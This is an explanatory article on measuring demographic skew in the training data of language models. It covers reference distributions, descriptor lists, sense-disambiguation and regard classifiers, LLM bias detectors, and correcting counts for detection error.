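# Auditing the training data of language models for demographic bias with distribution tests

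## What does it mean for training data to be skewed across demographic groups?

A large language model gets nearly all of its ability to produce text from a collection of documents called its corpus. Some demographic groups, meaning people who share an attribute such as gender, race, religion, age or disability, are mentioned more often in the corpus than others. The groups also appear near different words. One may appear near words for science and money, for example, and another near words for family or crime. An audit for demographic bias measures these differences. The auditor counts the documents that mention each group, compares the counts with a stated standard, and uses a statistical test to judge whether chance could explain the gap.

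### How a model learns from its corpus

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer splits ordinary text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" more often than "he" does, these adjustments raise the probability of "she" in that place, without anyone writing a rule about nurses. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta pretrained its models of that name on 2 trillion tokens. An auditor has to rely on counts because no one can read that much text.

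Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses to instructions. Preference training then shifts it towards responses that people or other models have ranked higher, and some developers add a stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as the result of a sum. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) follows one model, OLMo 3, through all of these stages. This was possible because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data along with a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage. OLMo 3's fine-tuning set alone holds about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses. The training data of a modern assistant thus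 consists of several collections, and an auditor has to specify which one they are examining. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets out the common view that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, while post-training mainly changes its style. That is a reason to audit the pretraining corpus first and the post-training data afterwards.

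An auditor of data measures the text itself, while an auditor of a model prompts the model, counts what appears in its responses, and needs no access to the corpus. Udagawa and colleagues audited data by sampling more than 3 million English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining, and measuring how sentences in them describe the people that 97 group terms refer to. They did not pretrain a model on the text to see what it would write. An auditor cannot tell from counts in a corpus what a model will write, or from a model's responses where the patterns in them came from.

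### Three things that can be uneven

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents, of which 6,000 mention only men and 4,000 mention only women. A surgeon appears in 1,000 of the documents, 800 that mention men and 200 that mention women.

| | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 6,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| Documents that mention a surgeon | 800 | 200 | 20% |
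| Surgeon documents to expect if surgeons had no link to gender | 600 | 400 | 40% |

The top row shows a representation skew, which is a difference between a group's share of the data and its share in a stated reference distribution (the shares the auditor compares the data against). Women fall ten percentage points short of an equal share, but the same 4,000 documents might be too many under a different reference distribution.

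The lower rows show an association skew, a difference between groups in the occupations, traits, diseases or tone they appear with. The smaller number of documents about women would by itself reduce the number about female surgeons from 500 to 400, but the corpus has only 200. Surgeons appear in 13.3% of the documents about men and 5% of those about women. Either skew can exist without the other. With 600 documents about male surgeons and 400 about female surgeons, the corpus would still underrepresent women but would not link surgery to either gender. The association would remain if the corpus represented both genders equally, with 5,000 documents about each, but still had 800 about male surgeons and 200 about female surgeons.

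The third thing is authorship, which the table does not measure. The table would be the same whether men wrote all 10,000 documents or half of them.

Measures of skew can also disagree in real corpora. In OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, Gadhia and colleagues found 7.7% more female-coded nouns and pronouns than male-coded ones. But when they used an automatic classifier to label the gender associated with each mention of 15 occupations, most of the occupations came out predominantly male. An auditor could therefore correctly report a slight skew towards women by counting gendered words or, allowing for the classifier's mistakes, a skew towards men by looking at occupations.

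A group can be associated with a particular tone as well as particular topics, and counting mentions does not measure that tone. Udagawa and colleagues classified sentences by regard, meaning whether the wording casts the group in a positive, neutral or negative light. Among the racial and ethnic terms they tracked, "white" had the highest share of sentences with negative regard, at over 20%.

Counting mentions of a group is also different from counting the people in the text who belong to it. In Meta's audit of its Llama 2 corpus, about three quarters of the English documents contained a gender pronoun, counting "they" as one. Of those documents, 51% contained a form of "he" and 28% a form of "she" (some contained both). But among the far fewer documents with an explicit term for gender or sex, "female" appeared in 50% and "male" in 39%. Touvron and colleagues suggest, without testing it,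 that writers state what they don't take for granted, so they write "female" where they would have left "male" unstated. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024), a study of the diseases that online text mentions alongside race and gender, uses a similar "white default" to explain why writers use white racial terms less often.

Wikipedia, whose editors are mostly men, is the clearest case of skewed authorship. Wagner, Garcia and colleagues (2015), in *It's a Man's Wikipedia?*, checked six language editions against three separate lists of notable people. The editions covered the women on the lists about as fully as the men, or slightly more so, so by this measure the mostly male editors had not left women out. But only 12,685 of the 109,481 articles that matched the longest list were about women, far from an equal share. And if the lists include only exceptionally famous women, the comparison makes Wikipedia's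 coverage look more even than it is, a risk that Wagner and colleagues tried to reduce by using three lists. Word associations, unlike coverage, were clearly skewed. In the English edition, words such as "divorced" were 4.4 times as likely to occur in an article about a woman as in one about a man.

Skews in authorship, representation and association can even move in opposite directions over time. Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018), in *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, studied 104,000 works of fiction, most of them from 1780 to 2007. Between 1850 and 1950, authorship and representation grew more skewed, as women's share of the titles fell from roughly half to roughly a quarter and the share of description that went to female characters also shrank. Meanwhile, association grew less skewed, as the language used to describe characters became less gendered. A statistical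 model that predicted a character's gender from the surrounding words, with obvious giveaways removed, was right about 76% of the time at its peak in the nineteenth century and about 66% by the early twenty-first. Authorship and representation are related, since women got only a quarter to a third of the space for characters in books by men, but close to half in books by women. However, female characters lost ground in books by women as well, so the change in authorship cannot fully explain their decline.

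Authorship is also the hardest of the three to measure on the web, because crawled pages carry little reliable information about who wrote them. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) addressed this by collecting the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites. About three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations, and most of the sites they could locate were in the United States or the United Kingdom. They left out race and gender, since few such pages state them and guessing invites error. They also found that developers' filters change whose writing remains. One common set of rules for removing low-quality text discarded 31% of pages from sites in Eastern Asia and 26% from sites in Northern Europe, so an auditor should examine the corpus left after filtering.

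### Skew in the responses

A response skew is a difference between groups in how often, or how, a model's responses portray or treat them. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) looked for it with a single prompt, "Generate a profile for: <CAREER TERM> in the United States." For "chef", each response gave an imaginary chef's name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. A skew can't be seen in a single profile, so they collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each of three models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium) and 1,000 from a fourth, DeepSeek V3.1. Women are 23% of chefs in United States labour statistics, but they were 59% to 100% of the chefs in the profiles, depending on the model.

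That result is the opposite of the workforce's actual makeup, while other results exaggerate it. For example, 99.9% of Gemini's housekeepers were Hispanic. Much of the skew was also a lack of variation, since DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile in the typical occupation the same gender. Van der Linden and colleagues did not examine any training data, and they suggest shared web text only as a plausible cause.

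Representation (how often text mentions each group) is worth measuring separately from association (how often stereotyped terms occur near the group's name). *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad set of tests for language models, gives each its own score for generated text.

### Skew and unfairness

A skew is a measured fact, so two auditors who agree on the documents, the reference and the descriptors (the words or phrases they take as signs that a text mentions a group) should get the same number, whatever their politics. Calling that number unfair is a further claim that needs its own argument. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that many never gave such an argument. They ask researchers to state what is harmful, in what ways, to whom, and why. Harms can be allocational,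 as when a system hands out jobs or credit unfairly, or representational, as when it demeans a group or fails to acknowledge that the group exists. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues also point out that "racial bias" sometimes refers to what a text expresses and sometimes to how a system treats the text's author, which is another reason to distinguish who wrote a text from whom it mentions.

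In the invented surgeon example, someone might object that a hiring tool built on the corpus would rank female surgeons lower, or that a story-writing assistant would show children only male ones. Each objection combines a testable prediction with a judgement about what people are owed, and neither follows from the figure of 20%. A defender of the corpus could reply that it matches the profession, but that does not settle the matter either. Van der Linden and colleagues treat labour statistics as a "descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal", because a model that reproduces an unequal workforce can make the inequality seem natural.

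*Seeds of Stereotypes* argues that no clear ideal distribution exists. Matching the population could nearly eliminate mentions of small groups, such as Pacific Islanders, from what models write. Deleting every mention of race or sex from medical text would remove information about real links between diseases and groups, which can improve care.

*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) argues that a model's skewed associations are often completely independent of differences in its performance between groups of users. For one to cause the other, members of a group would have to write about their own group more than outsiders do, and in different terms. Sometimes they do, but an auditor cannot assume it. Correcting the surgeon documents might therefore not improve the model's performance for a female surgeon who uses it. Counting is still useful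 because a skew in the data is a possible cause of harm and indicates which responses to check.

An audit needs separate evidence for whether the training data is skewed and whether that skew reaches the model's responses. If a model trained on the invented corpus wrote a thousand stories about surgeons, 800 men would match the data. A count of 950 would be amplification, meaning a larger skew in the responses than in the data, and 500 would mean that something other than these counts had shaped the stories. Skew in the responses can't be inferred from skew in the data, because published findings differ. *How far can bias go?* (2024) reports that imbalances in pretraining data strongly influence a model and even grow in it, whereas Gadhia and colleagues found that neither skew in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data explained why the model assumed more women after that stage.

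## Over-represented or under-represented compared with what?

In the invented corpus, 200 of the 1,000 documents that mention a surgeon are about women. Whether that 20% share is too low or too high depends on the reference distribution. It is too low compared with an equal split, matches a workforce in which 20% of surgeons are women, and is too high compared with a workforce in which 10% are.

| Reference distribution | Documents about women to expect | Actual number | Representation ratio | Total variation distance |
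|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 500 | 200 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Workforce with 20% women | 200 | 200 | 1 | 0 |
| Workforce with 10% women | 100 | 200 | 2 | 0.1 |

The representation ratio, a measure from *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), is a group's observed share divided by its share in the reference distribution. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. When women are 30 percentage points below an equal share and men are 30 points above it, the distance is 0.3. The distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap) and, unlike the ratio, does not show which group is over-represented.

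A distribution test can't find a skew in a share such as 20% without a reference to compare it with. Choosing the reference is only partly a factual matter. Labour statistics can establish how many surgeons are women, but not whether documents about surgeons ought to have the same share. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this the missing-target problem and distinguishes a reference, which describes a population, from a target, which someone has adopted as the standard and therefore has to defend.

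Zheng and colleagues had six models each invent a chief executive in the United States 30 times. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. Women are 33.0% of actual chief executives there and 49.8% of residents, so they were over-represented compared with both figures and with equal shares. The choice of reference changes only the size of the skew here, whereas in the surgeon example it changes the direction. Zheng and colleagues also measured how far the race, religion and sexual orientation of invented characters were from national population shares, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used equal shares instead and kept the same responses, individual scores changed by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, depending on the model. They were scoring responses, but an auditor who changes the reference when testing a corpus faces the same problem.

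### The candidates

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* uses equal shares, so a model counts as unbiased if it mentions each group at the same rate. This standard requires no outside statistics and does not reproduce inequality in the labour market. For men and women, it is also close to the makeup of most populations. With more groups, however, the result depends on how the auditor defines the categories. If they are White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, each should get 25%. If the auditor splits Asian into East Asian and South Asian, each category should get 20%, so the expected share for all Asians rises to 40% although the population is the same. Zheng and colleagues raise this objection and add that equal shares for groups give each member of a small group more weight than each member of a large one.

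Census shares avoid that problem because they give every person the same weight. Zheng and colleagues use them for prompts that name a role and a country. They reason that such a prompt refers to the country's public, and that treating some members of that public as incompatible with the role needs a justification. They present this as a premise that others may reject.

A census is difficult to use as a baseline because the auditor must decide which population to count, and when. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a million fictitious Korean profiles with official statistics on sex, age and province. The total variation distance ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0222 depending on which month's population register they used. With 2024 figures, it was 0.0056 against a census count of Korean nationals and 0.0142 when the count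 included foreign residents. People aged 70 and over made up 15.17% of the profiles, which almost matched the register for January 2025 (15.20%) but was more than a percentage point below the register for April 2026 (16.30%). These distances are all small and would hardly affect a gap as large as 0.3, but they could overturn a claim that a dataset matches the population.

For a model with users around the world, a suitable census may not exist. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of computer-generated faces, notes that there are no direct global statistics on race. The study instead estimated them, mostly by assigning each country's whole population to one racial group, with India and Latin America both under "Others". Those estimates would give an auditor only a rough baseline for testing the corpus.

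Each group's share of an occupation's workforce is a more specific benchmark. Someone who asks who performs surgery presumably wants an accurate answer, and comparing the corpus with the workforce shows what writers have added to existing inequality. For a disease, the equivalent is each group's share of patients, which preserves real differences in risk. The objection is that today's workforce is partly a product of unequal education, barriers to promotion and discrimination. Zheng and colleagues therefore accept occupational shares as a target only when someone has defended the aim of reproducing the workforce, as in a labour-market simulation or a historical reconstruction. That seems right for a target, but an auditor can still use the same shares as a descriptive baseline, as van der Linden and colleagues do.

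A dataset can also be compared with the people a system will serve. Under *Statement 19* of an Australian government standard, for example, agencies should consider whether a dataset represents the "true population relevant to the purpose of the AI system". This works well for a tool with known users, such as one that answers questions from a single hospital's patients. But the developer of a general-purpose model can't list its future users when assembling the corpus, and counting current users would leave out anyone who stopped using the model because it served them badly. A system's mistakes can also harm people who don't use it, such as job applicants screened with a recruiter's hiring tool.

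Finally, an auditor could compare a web corpus with the people who write online. Developers could have collected text from any of these people, so the comparison can show what collection and filtering changed. But it cannot show earlier exclusions, because it leaves out people who never publish anything online. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, cite a 2011 study by Mislove and colleagues which found that Twitter users did not match the United States population in geography, gender or race. The comparison also covers only the people who wrote the documents, not the people mentioned in them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, point out that someone outside a group may have written a text that names it. A corpus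 could match the religions of online writers exactly even if non-Muslims wrote most of its text about Muslims.

### Mirroring the world or correcting it

Many disagreements about references stem from a dispute between people who want data to mirror the world and people who want it not to repeat past exclusion. Chasalow and Levy (2021) discuss an early version in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*. In the 1880s, American life insurers gave Black customers two thirds of the benefit that white customers got for the same premium, and defended this with mortality figures from the 1870 census and other data. Opponents replied that figures from the era of slavery could not represent a free future, and that equal treatment was a matter of right even if the figures were accurate. From 1884, campaigners won anti-discrimination laws in several northern states.

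Newer statistics will settle the objection that the 20% figure for surgeons is out of date because more women have since qualified, but not the objection that girls should not grow up reading almost only about male surgeons.

One argument for matching a corpus to the population is that a model trained on equal numbers of male and female surgeons might give users the impression that the profession is balanced, and so hide the inequality that the correction was meant to address. Another is that a sample that matches the population tends to give the lowest average error on that population. But writers choose subjects because they are famous, unusual or newsworthy, so even a faithful record of everything people have written would not match the population. Making the corpus match the workforce is therefore also a correction, towards a different reference than equal numbers.

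Those who want to make up for past exclusion have to say how far the correction should go. *Laissez-Faire Harms* treats matching census shares as a lower standard than deliberately over-representing under-served groups, which means giving them more than their census share. Zheng and colleagues reply, in effect, that this aim can't yet serve as a reference. The auditor would need to state which groups gain, by how much and on what grounds, and whose share shrinks.

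Much of the dispute is about what a corpus is for, and one corpus has many uses. A user who asks what proportion of surgeons are women needs the workforce figure, but a user who asks for a story about a surgeon does not need a character drawn at random from the profession. A corpus could contain the true percentage and also as many stories about female surgeons as male ones. Only an experiment can show whether a model trained on it would report the true percentage while writing about female and male surgeons equally often.

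### What "representative" can mean

Calling a dataset representative often hides the choice of reference. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller examined the word in four papers in 1979 and 1980. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard list the six uses they identified:

- praise for the data without any supporting argument
- the absence of selective forces, as in a random sample
- a miniature of the population, with every group in proportion
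- a typical or ideal case
- coverage of the population's variety
- a placeholder for a sampling method that the writer specifies later

These meanings of "representative" can conflict. If 20% of surgeons are women, a dataset that mirrors the workforce needs 200 documents about female surgeons in every 1,000 about surgeons. A dataset designed for coverage might need only 50, provided they show the variety of female surgeons. A dataset of typical cases might include no women if the typical surgeon is a man.

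Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard checked 108 papers that introduced datasets at a major machine-learning conference in 2021. Coverage, meaning that the data includes the population's variety, featured in 61% of them. The idea of a miniature, meaning that the data matches the population's proportions, featured in 14%, and 9% simply asserted that their data was representative. So a developer and a critic can both use "representative" correctly and still disagree about whether a group has enough documents.

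Chasalow and Levy explain that no sample can match a population in every respect, because the number of characteristics to match has no limit. Someone has to decide which ones matter, and that decision can exclude people. Their example is *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. Its authors chose a city "as representative as possible" of American life but left the city's Black residents out of their results, and many readers took the book as a portrait of the nation. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word *representative* "can rarely stand alone", so a writer has to add of whom and in what respect.

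Researchers often do not say which population they are comparing with. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on whether language models represent demographic groups, and 75 of them (36%) named no target population. On average across attributes, 38% of papers did not list the subgroups they had studied, and a fifth of all papers did not break down their results by group. Only 22% included any gender besides male and female. For race, 35% included groups such as Native Americans or Pacific Islanders, or studied populations outside the United States.

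The omissions were more common in papers with favourable results. Among papers that named no population, 45% concluded that models were representative, compared with 22% of those that explicitly studied the United States. Of the papers that judged models representative, 47% did not list their racial subgroups, compared with 9% of those that judged them unrepresentative. Vagueness may not have caused the favourable results, because many of the papers without a population tested methods for reducing bias, and Sen and colleagues counted such a paper as positive if its method worked. The review also covers studies of how models behave rather than audits of training data, but an audit that doesn't name its population is open to the same doubt.

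### When a fair share is too few

If a group makes up 0.5% of the population, matching the census exactly would give it only five of the 1,000 surgeon documents. A test against census shares would show no skew, but a model could learn little about the group's surgeons from five documents, and a single unusual biography would make up a fifth of them.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured this trade-off with survey records from California, in which 0.9% of people were Native American. They trained simple statistical models to predict income from samples of about 31,000 people. A miniature sample of that size contains roughly 280 Native Americans. A coverage sample, which favoured people whose records were unlike most others, raised the average error by about 5% but cut the gap between predictions for white and Native American people by about a third. Some of that gap reflects real differences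 in income, but a second measure that accounts for actual incomes also fell. The coverage sample also gave lower errors in 41 of the 50 other places they tested (49 states and Puerto Rico), so matching one population closely can make a model worse for others.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, offer a formula for why numbers matter as well as shares. They model the error for a group *g* as approximately

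σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the number from all groups, and δ is the error that more data can't remove. The exponents p and q set how fast error falls as examples are added, and σ² and τ² set the weight of the first and second terms. The first term shrinks only when the group gains examples, but the second shrinks when any group does, because a model can apply some of what it learns from one group to another.

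Each further example helps less than the one before, so replacing some examples from a large group with examples from a small one can reduce the average error for the whole population. If all groups have the same constants, the best allocation gives minorities more than their population share. For example, if p is 1, the ideal shares are proportional to the square roots of the population shares, so a minority that is 1% of the population should supply about 9% of the examples. By this argument, over-representing a small group can improve overall accuracy as well as fairness to that group.

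The formula describes models whose predictions can be scored as right or wrong, and it applies only once each group has some minimum number of examples. It doesn't give a minimum for a language model. This minimum would presumably depend on what the model has to learn, because learning to recognise a group's name takes less text than learning to describe its members in a hundred occupations.

The size of the corpus matters as well as the group's share of it. In a corpus of ten billion documents, a group with a 0.01% share has a million documents, which may be plenty for general knowledge of the group. The shortage is more likely to appear in narrow combinations, such as older women from that group who work as surgeons. Giving extra weight to the few existing documents is only a partial remedy. Rolf and colleagues found that weighting can help, but that the makeup of the dataset affected performance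 more consistently. Heavy weights also make the results depend on a handful of examples.

A minimum number of documents per group is also not a reference distribution because, as Zheng and colleagues note, it does not determine how to divide the rest of the data among the groups. An auditor has to check the minimum separately, by reporting each group's number of documents alongside its share.

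## How are demographic groups found and counted in a corpus?

To measure a group's share of a corpus, an auditor chooses a unit to count, draws a sample, detects mentions of people, assigns each mention to a group and adds up the results. A mistake at any step can make the corpus look more or less skewed than it is.

### Units and samples

Mentions of a group can be counted by token, sentence or document, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a corpus consists of one long biography with 300 references to a man and two news items with five references each to a woman. Women appear in two thirds of the documents but account for about 3% of the references. Document counts show how many separate texts mention a group, while token counts more closely reflect what the model is trained on, because a long document gives it more words to predict than a short one.

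Document lengths vary enormously within a corpus. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) examined ten corpora, including The Pile, a public collection used to train several open models. The longest document in The Pile, an encyclopedia of the social sciences, has 28 million tokens, while the average document has about 1,360. Counting tokens instead of documents therefore gives the encyclopedia as much weight as about 20,000 average documents.

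An auditor also has to state the denominator. In Meta's audit of its Llama 2 corpus, "female" appeared in 50% of the documents that had a term for gender or sex. Only 5.9% of documents had such a term, so "female" appeared in about 3% of the whole English corpus. *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023) divides by the total number of words instead, so that its scores do not depend on document length.

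A random sample is enough for common groups. Muller and colleagues took 100,000 web documents per language, in which a group with a 1% share would appear about 1,000 times, but one with a 0.01% share would appear about ten times, too few for a reliable estimate. Auditors can instead collect sentences for each group up to a fixed limit, as Udagawa and colleagues did with a limit of 100,000 sentences per group term. They can then compare the tone of the sentences, but not how often the groups appear, because a common group and a rare one can both reach the limit.

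Duplicate documents also complicate counting. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, a public imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. An auditor measuring what a model was exposed to should count every copy, since the model trains on all of them. But a press release that appears a thousand times reflects one writer's decision about whom to mention, so a statistical test that treats the copies as independent will overstate the evidence.

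To count rare terms exactly, the auditor has to search the whole corpus. The software that Elazar and colleagues released includes a counting tool, which reads the entire corpus and tallies whatever the auditor has defined. It also includes a search tool, which uses an index of the documents that contain each word, so the auditor can find documents with both "she" and "surgeon" without reading the corpus again. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and Choi (2025) describe a more compact index that finds exact strings of text. They indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on one machine, and estimate that 75 such machines would need 19 hours. Both systems reduce the work of counting, but they match strings, so a search for "black" returns text about cars as well as people.

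### Lists of descriptors

The simplest detector searches each document for words on a list of descriptors and reports each match as a mention. For gender, the list can be as short as the pronouns. *ROBBIE* (2023), a study of bias in language models that also counted descriptors in training datasets, used "she", "her", "hers" and "herself" for women and the matching forms of "he" for men. Pronouns are frequent and seldom ambiguous, but in English they indicate only gender. First names can indicate a person's group even when the text never states it, since most people called Maria, for example, are women. But many names are common to several genders or ethnic groups, and a list of names from one country can assign people to the wrong group in another.

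For other attributes, auditors often use HolisticBias, a list of nearly 600 American English descriptors covering 13 attributes, from religion and nationality to disability and body type. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I'm sorry to hear that*, created it to write test prompts for models, but Meta and *ROBBIE* both used it to count documents. Smith and colleagues started with their own suggestions and added related words from a database of synonyms and antonyms and a model of word similarity. They then asked more than two dozen people, including members of the groups concerned, for corrections and additions. They acknowledge that the list has few nationalities and only the most basic terms for race. Lists have the advantage that anyone can see which word produced a result and argue about whether it belongs.

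The choice of which gendered words to count can reverse a finding. *Transcending the "Male Code"* (2023) analysed MASSIVE, a dataset of requests to voice assistants. One count found 243 feminine words and 185 masculine ones, with "mom" alone appearing 63 times. Another found 209 feminine and 256 masculine. An auditor should therefore publish the word list and check whether the result holds with a different one.

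Ambiguous words are harder to count. When Touvron and colleagues reported the most common descriptors in the Llama 2 corpus, they left out "white", "black" and "straight" because these words have many other uses. This avoided inflated figures but removed the most obvious words for two racial groups and for heterosexual people.

Several descriptors can also refer to the same group, so their counts can't simply be added. If "Latina" appears in 3% of documents and "Hispanic" in 4%, the share with at least one of them could be anywhere from 4% to 7%, depending on how often they appear together. *ROBBIE* suggests clustering descriptors to better represent specific groups, but this would require decisions that people can dispute. For example, Udagawa and colleagues put "Jewish" under religion, while the benchmark in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen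 and colleagues, 2025) puts it under both religion and race. Combinations of attributes also need care, because a document that contains "Black" and "woman" may be describing two different people.

### Discarding false hits and classifying tone

Udagawa and colleagues, who work at IBM, built a pipeline that keeps the word list but adds two trained classifiers. It has three steps.

The pipeline first searches sentences for 97 keywords in ten classes, such as "Asian", "blind", "vegan" and "rural". Udagawa and colleagues consulted the diversity policies of international companies to choose the classes. They gathered keyword suggestions from a language model and other resources, then edited the list by hand. The classes do not cover age, marital status or political belief, and the keyword list omits many nationalities and disabilities.

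The next step is word sense disambiguation, which means deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. Ordinary dictionaries don't separate the sense of "Asian" in "Asian visitors" from the one in "Asian cuisine", so Udagawa and colleagues wrote a short definition for each keyword, such as "a person of Asian race/ethnicity". A classifier reads the sentence, the keyword and the definition, and decides whether the keyword has that meaning. It should count "black" in "a black teacher" but not in "a black car". It should also discard "blind date", "poor reviews", female fireflies, vegan nail polish and a photographer whose first name is Christian.

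To train this classifier, they drew 1,000 sentences per keyword from Common Crawl and had Mixtral-8x22B, a large open-weight language model, label each one. The model explained how the sentence used the keyword, then answered yes, no or unsure, with "unsure" counted as no. They used the labels to train RoBERTa, a much smaller model that can process large amounts of text with little compute. The two models had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a small set of keywords that people also labelled, agreement ranged from 0.56 to 0.70, both among people and between people and models. So the classifier is about as consistent as a human annotator, but human annotators often disagree about whether a word refers to a person.

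In the last step, another classifier labels each sentence's regard for the person as positive, neutral or negative. For each keyword, Udagawa and colleagues had a smaller version of Mixtral label 50,000 sentences that had passed the filter, and again trained RoBERTa on the labels. Under their instructions, achievements and ability count as positive, and crimes or a lack of ability as negative. For example, a sentence about the first Asian baseball player to achieve some feat is positive, one about Asian consumers' taste for spicy food is neutral, and one about an Asian match-fixing gang is negative.

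The classifier had an overall F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The score fell to 0.82 when each category had equal weight, which suggests that the classifier did worse on less common categories. Two versions of Mixtral had checked the test labels, so the scores mostly measure how well the small classifier reproduces Mixtral's output, including any bias in it.

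Negative regard reflects the kinds of stories a group appears in, not whether the writer is hostile to the group. An accurate news report that three white men assaulted someone counts as negative for "white", while a sentence saying that not every white person is racist counts as neutral. Udagawa and colleagues argue that too many negative stories about a group can promote a stereotype, even when each one is harmless.

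The filter can only remove keyword matches, so it should discard "blind date" but will not find "a man who lost his sight", which contains no keyword. It therefore reduces false hits but not the number of people missed, which Udagawa and colleagues do not estimate.

### How well do language models detect bias?

An auditor could ask a language model to read each text instead of using the list. Majumdar and colleagues tested models on a narrower task: deciding whether a text was biased against people because of any of nine attributes and, if so, which ones. A neutral mention of a group did not count, nor did a complaint that people treat every Black person as a criminal. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model could find hostile or stereotyped text in a corpus, but not how well it could count every mention of a group.

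They assembled 46,781 English texts from twelve existing datasets of stereotypes, hate speech and sentences that link gender to occupations. About 70% of the texts were biased, and roughly 12% of those targeted more than one attribute. Some of the models were large and worked from a written policy, either alone or with five or ten labelled examples similar to the text in question. Others were smaller models that Majumdar and colleagues had fine-tuned on part of the benchmark. These are some of the results:

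| Model | Method | Biased texts missed | Unbiased texts flagged | Largest gap in miss rate between attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Policy only | 44.0% | 18.4% | 51 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Policy only | 10.8% | 68.6% | 61 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Policy and ten examples | 4.6% | 55.7% | 27 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Policy and ten examples | 7.5% | 55.2% | 20 points |
| RoBERTa-large | Fine-tuned | 3.3% | 32.5% | 19 points |
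| DeBERTa-v2-XL | Fine-tuned | 4.7% | 22.5% | 21 points |

The final column matters most for an audit that compares groups. With a gap of 21 points, a detector could miss 5% of the biased texts about one attribute and 26% of those about another. Detection was consistently weakest for nationality and physical appearance. These gaps are between whole attributes, such as nationality and gender. Majumdar and colleagues leave gaps between individual groups, such as women and men, to future work. An auditor who wants to compare Muslims with Christians would have to measure the miss rate for each.

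Texts that targeted two attributes at once were harder for the fine-tuned models. For texts that targeted both gender and sexual orientation, RoBERTa-large's miss rate differed by up to 44 points from its miss rate for texts that targeted only one of them. The gap for Llama 3.1 70B with ten examples was 16 points. Llama Guard, which Meta designed to moderate conversations with AI systems, recognised hate speech well but missed nearly all the sentences that tied gender to occupations.

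The newest of these models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. Small classifiers are still much faster, though. The smallest RoBERTa model took about 13 milliseconds per text and Llama 3.1 70B about 590, so reading a billion texts one after another would take five months with RoBERTa and almost 19 years with Llama. However, the fine-tuned models had trained on texts from the same twelve datasets used in the test, an advantage they would not have on ordinary web pages.

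False alarms would also be a much bigger problem on the web than in the benchmark, because biased texts would be rarer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 web texts are biased. At its error rates, DeBERTa would find about 95 of them but also flag more than 2,200 of the other 9,900, so only about 4% of the texts it flagged would be biased.

### Correcting for detection errors

A detector that misses one group more often than another can make equally common groups look unequal. Suppose that two groups each appear in 10% of documents, and that a detector finds 90% of the documents about one group and 60% of those about the other. With no false hits, the observed shares are 9% and 6%, so the first group seems to appear 50% more often than the second. A larger sample would not correct this error, and would make the auditor more confident in the wrong result.

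If the error rates are known, the auditor can correct the shares. Sensitivity is the proportion of documents mentioning a group that the detector finds, and specificity is the proportion of the other documents that it correctly passes over. The observed share mixes true detections with false ones:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

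true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it this way for language models that grade other models' responses, and the same algebra applies to a detector of demographic groups.

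Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% flags 30% of documents as mentioning a group. The true share is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or about 38%. In a sample of 1,000 documents, about 385 would mention the group, and the detector would find 269 of them. It would also wrongly flag 31 of the other 615, for a total of 300.

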